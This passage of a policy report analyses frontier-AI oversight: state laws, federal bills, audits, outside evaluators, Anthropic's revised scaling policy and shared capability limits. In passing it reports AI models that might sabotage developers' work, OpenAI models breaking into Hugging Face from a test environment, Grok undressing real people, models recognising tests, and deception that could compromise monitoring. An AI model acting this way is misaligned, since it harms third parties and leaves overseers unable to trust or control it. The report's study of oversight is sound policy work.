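The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, borrows much from the other two. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), says the law requires incident reports and gives employees confidential ways to raise concerns. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026) adds that developers must issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially changed model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties concerning frameworks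 and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. California and New York have no such rule. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the company with €20 billion in turnover, a fine of that size would be tiny compared with the EU's maximum, though bad publicity might cost it more.

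A yearly audit comes too late to affect most launch decisions. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about six months, so a yearly audit could have examined all three only after their release. An audit could still find that a company had skipped its own tests, and expecting one gives staff a reason to keep good records. The CCIA, a technology trade group, objects that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Auditors have about 18 months between the law's signing and the 2028 start to build one.

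Little evidence exists yet on whether the state laws make launches safer, because only California's has been in force, and for less than a year. The laws probably influence releases well beyond the three states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models across the country. All three laws focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so they would do little about a chatbot that flatters users or a health chatbot that misses a stroke.

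### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Approval required before launch? | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
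| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes, for advanced models | Government evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No, but the regulator could block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | No, but the regulator could block a model | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and companies would probably release several more generations of models before then. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a company could still face the audits in Illinois.

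If officials haven't finished their work by the planned launch date, a model that needs their approval has to wait, but one they only have the power to block can still go on sale.

### Should a government approve each launch?

Suppose a regulator needs 60 days to test a model, and 1 in 50 models is dangerous. If the law requires approval before launch, the 49 safe models reach users 60 days late. If the regulator can only block models it finds dangerous, all 50 launch immediately and the public can use the dangerous one for up to 60 days. That exposure may be better than delaying 49 useful products if the company can fix the fault by restoring an earlier version. But if the model could help someone start an epidemic, or the company is about to publish the model's weights, withdrawing it later may be useless.

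Supporters of approval can also point out that companies have a reason to launch too early when they bear only part of the damage, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A fine corrects this only if officials discover the violation and the fine is large enough. Approval would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would have less reason to fear losing customers to them while it ran more tests.

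Opponents of government approval can reply that the regulator would have much the same evidence as the company, with the same limits on what a test that finds no problems can prove. Users may also trust a product more than they should because a government approved it. Approval would therefore work better alongside a phased rollout than in place of one.

Requiring approval also gives officials power over products they dislike for other reasons. Published standards would make favouritism easier to detect than it was in the dispute over Fable 5. But China's published standard still includes political censorship, so a law would also need to limit which risks officials may consider.

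If the regulator has too few skilled staff, companies wait longer without their models being checked any better. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. If 15 companies each released four models a year, the Commission's 36 evaluators could spend about seven months of one person's time on each model, provided they did nothing else. But the drafters warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. With 300 a year, each would get about six weeks of one person's time.

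These numbers support requiring approval only for models that could cause severe and irreversible harm. A regulator could let companies launch less capable models after notifying it, and concentrate its staff on models like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI itself rated Critical for cybersecurity. This rule would have the same weakness as Meta's automated reviews, because a dangerous model that the company wrongly placed in the lower tier would launch without an official check.

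An approval office that reviewed only public launches would miss the pre-release dangers METR warned about, even if it were well staffed. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment. The EU's Code covers development and internal use as well as sale, and the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they might see such problems before a launch date is set.

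## Company review compared with outside oversight

Besides governments, a company's own reviewers can check its decision to launch. The company can also bring in outside evaluators to test a model, and independent auditors could examine the company as a whole. The auditors' column below mostly describes a proposal, because few people yet audit AI companies this way.

| | Internal reviewers | Contracted evaluators | Independent auditors | Regulators |
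|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Widest | Often only the model's replies | Internal records and staff as well as models | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Expertise | Know the product best | Deep knowledge of a few risks | Broad, if they hire specialists | Limited by budgets and salaries |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Weeks to years | Often months |
| Independence | Low | Partial, since the company chooses them | High, if the company neither chooses nor pays them | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure |
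| Power to stop a launch | Yes, unless superiors overrule them | None | None of their own | Depends on the law |
| Duty to publish | Only where a law or company policy requires it | Set by contract | A public summary | Varies |

Company review and outside oversight have different weaknesses, so they can support each other. Google's leaders could reportedly overrule a staff evaluation of Bard in private, which would have been harder if an outside evaluator had been about to publish the same finding.

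### How well companies keep their own rules

In 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including red teaming their models, protecting the weights and reporting risks publicly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

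OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, partly because those teams' assessments are a step before launch.

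A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so it doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. OpenAI, despite its high score, lost points on reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Some reports come out too late to inform users at launch. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after releasing the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often leave out how outside testers worked, or even who they were.

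The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a more recent comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C- on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping far more capable AI under control.

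The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement and, as eWeek points out, don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute also gives each company specific advice. It recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it found it unclear whether any group could halt a launch without the executives' consent.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), the company judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but the change also shows how easily a company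 that writes its own rules can extend a deadline after missing it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

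Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

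Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared. Some safeguards might also be beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

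Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to a delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. This may be the usual situation, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A later revision adds that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

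The argument about competitors, like Google's reasoning about rival models that are already public, is strongest for dangers that any of several models could cause. It is weaker for faults in a particular model, such as a tendency to sabotage its developer's work, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model safer to run.

Anthropic could have kept its old promise to pause by defining the next safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Yet a promise to pause is most valuable when competition makes pausing expensive, which is when Anthropic now wants more freedom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and asks why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic can't. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers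 found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to more disclosure, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly the full report, have 30 days to comment and may publish their criticism, apart from confidential details. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps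 choose the company's directors, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers.

### The November statement

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. The day before, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers. It said Anthropic used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, say that the center led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

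The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Some of the signers run technology companies. People with such different aims can agree that a company's image is misleading without agreeing on what the company should do.

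The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published the new policy with a long explanation on the day it took effect. Anthropic had answered similar criticism from a departing researcher in September by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Its first place in the Safety Index supports that reply, but being more careful than its competitors doesn't prove that Anthropic is careful enough to be safe.

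### What outside evaluators receive

Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outside evaluators worked as of January 2026. Most had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few organisations got more.

| | Usual access | Deeper access in published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time before launch | None, or days to a few weeks | Four weeks for METR with GPT-5 |
| Model version | The public version, or an early one through an API | Several versions of the model |
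| Safeguards | On | Off, in a version trained to answer every request |
| Other evidence | Published documents | The model's written reasoning, some internal documents and one staff interview |
| Right to publish | Set by a confidential contract | METR's public opinion on whether a company's redactions were reasonable |

Evaluators need to test a model both with and without its safeguards, as Microsoft's own team did with MAI-Image-1. If they test only the version with safeguards and get no dangerous output, they can't tell whether the model can't produce it or the safeguards blocked it.

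Companies limit how many requests outside evaluators can send and sometimes change the model during the test, so the results partly describe a version nobody will use. Evaluators also tend to have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer.

A few evaluations have gone beyond testing a model's replies. METR reviewed the methods and evidence in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used OpenAI's private statements about what it expected from future models, which helped METR look beyond the current model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, outside experts criticised drafts of its risk assessment. This meant they could influence the decision to publish while OpenAI still controlled the weights.

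### Who chooses and who pays

Philanthropists fund some outside evaluations of AI models, and AI companies pay for others. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may soften a harsh report to keep early access to the company's next model.

Choosing the evaluator gives a company another advantage. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. A company that hires one at random gets a clean report on a faulty model 20% of the time. If it hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report, it has a clean report to publish 67% of the time, even though every evaluator was honest. Requiring companies to disclose every evaluation they commission would prevent this.

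Financial auditors limit how much of their income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each of the nine companies in the Safety Index would get 11% of its income from each, which is above the stricter limit, and most evaluators would have fewer clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research on other sources of funding, such as insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers would have good reason to want accurate reports because they pay when something goes wrong, but they would care less about harms their policies exclude.

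### A proposal for four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use non-public information to check a company's safety claims, and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level of assurance | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with limited internal information | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
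| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | One or more systems, internal records, and staff in several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any part of the company, including model weights, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Computer hardware as well, with surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

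They recommend level one for advanced AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report one of the first audits at level one.

Auditors would examine the company as well as its models because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. In late January 2026, an audit of Grok's public account on X might have found that it mostly refused to put real people in bikinis, even though the Grok app reportedly still undressed them. A correct finding can also go out of date. A report on GPT-4o from early April 2025 would have described a different model from the one users got on 24 April. The proposal therefore calls for a full review of management once or twice a year, an extra review for each major release or incident, and automated monitoring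 for changes in between. An audit would automatically become invalid if the company changed something important.

For the largest companies, a shortage of skilled people is probably a bigger obstacle to outside audits than money. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.001% of what it raised in November, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Companies might also give these evaluators no more time before a launch than they do now. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out or promote audits, so they have an interest in the idea. They also acknowledge that financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave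 the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

### Drug trials and the Boeing 737 MAX

People often compare gradual release to drug trials. Researchers typically give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients and then to thousands, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. Each step exposes more people only if the last one went well, as in a phased rollout. Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate at 1 in 1,000, so there could still be 1,000 cases among a million users. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval.

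The comparison with drug trials fails when a product changes during its release. A drug's formula stays the same, but Google had moved Bard to a new model before it dropped the waitlist. Patients in a trial also consent to most of the risk themselves, whereas many of the people Grok undressed in images had never used it. Unlike drug companies, AI companies also have to plan for attackers who change tactics. They could still copy two practices from large drug trials. Researchers decide before the start what result would count as success, and an independent committee often monitors the data and can recommend stopping the trial.

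The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company certify its own product. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys of Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

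AI reviewers can face similar pressure, as when OpenAI planned GPT-4o's launch party before safety tests had begun. But Boeing's staff worked under a regulator that had set the standards and could ground the aircraft. Many AI products have no comparable standard set by a regulator, so the company's review is backed by less outside oversight than Boeing's was. A crash is also obvious, and investigators can usually trace its cause, whereas nobody may notice if a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice. AI is easier to deal with in one respect, because a company can withdraw a hosted model from every user within a day or so.

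The crashes are also a warning about outside oversight. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on the company's, and may end up approving whatever they recommend.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company after launch for unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies as part of an inquiry it began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.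 Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

With a subpoena, the FTC can demand internal records without the company's consent, which evaluators can rarely do. It can then compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. The inquiries don't show that either company broke the law, and they come too late to prevent harm from products already on sale.

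This kind of enforcement may discourage companies from making clear promises, as may California's fines for breaking a published framework. Laws that require specific tests or disclosures avoid that problem because they apply whether or not a company has promised anything.

### Limits that companies would share

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared limits on capability is aimed at the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. If the same limits bound every leading company, a careful company would risk less by waiting. The agreement would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores.

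Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Practical tests would measure those abilities more directly, but companies could train for them, and models may recognise them as tests.

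Any shared limit would also need someone to check that companies kept to it. A developer that suspects a rival of secretly training a more capable model has a strong reason to do the same, and neither of the first two levels of audit could rule out secret training. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest level partly for agreements on shared limits, such as one between the United States and China. In January they guessed that this level of audit might be ready by late 2027 if substantial investment began soon.
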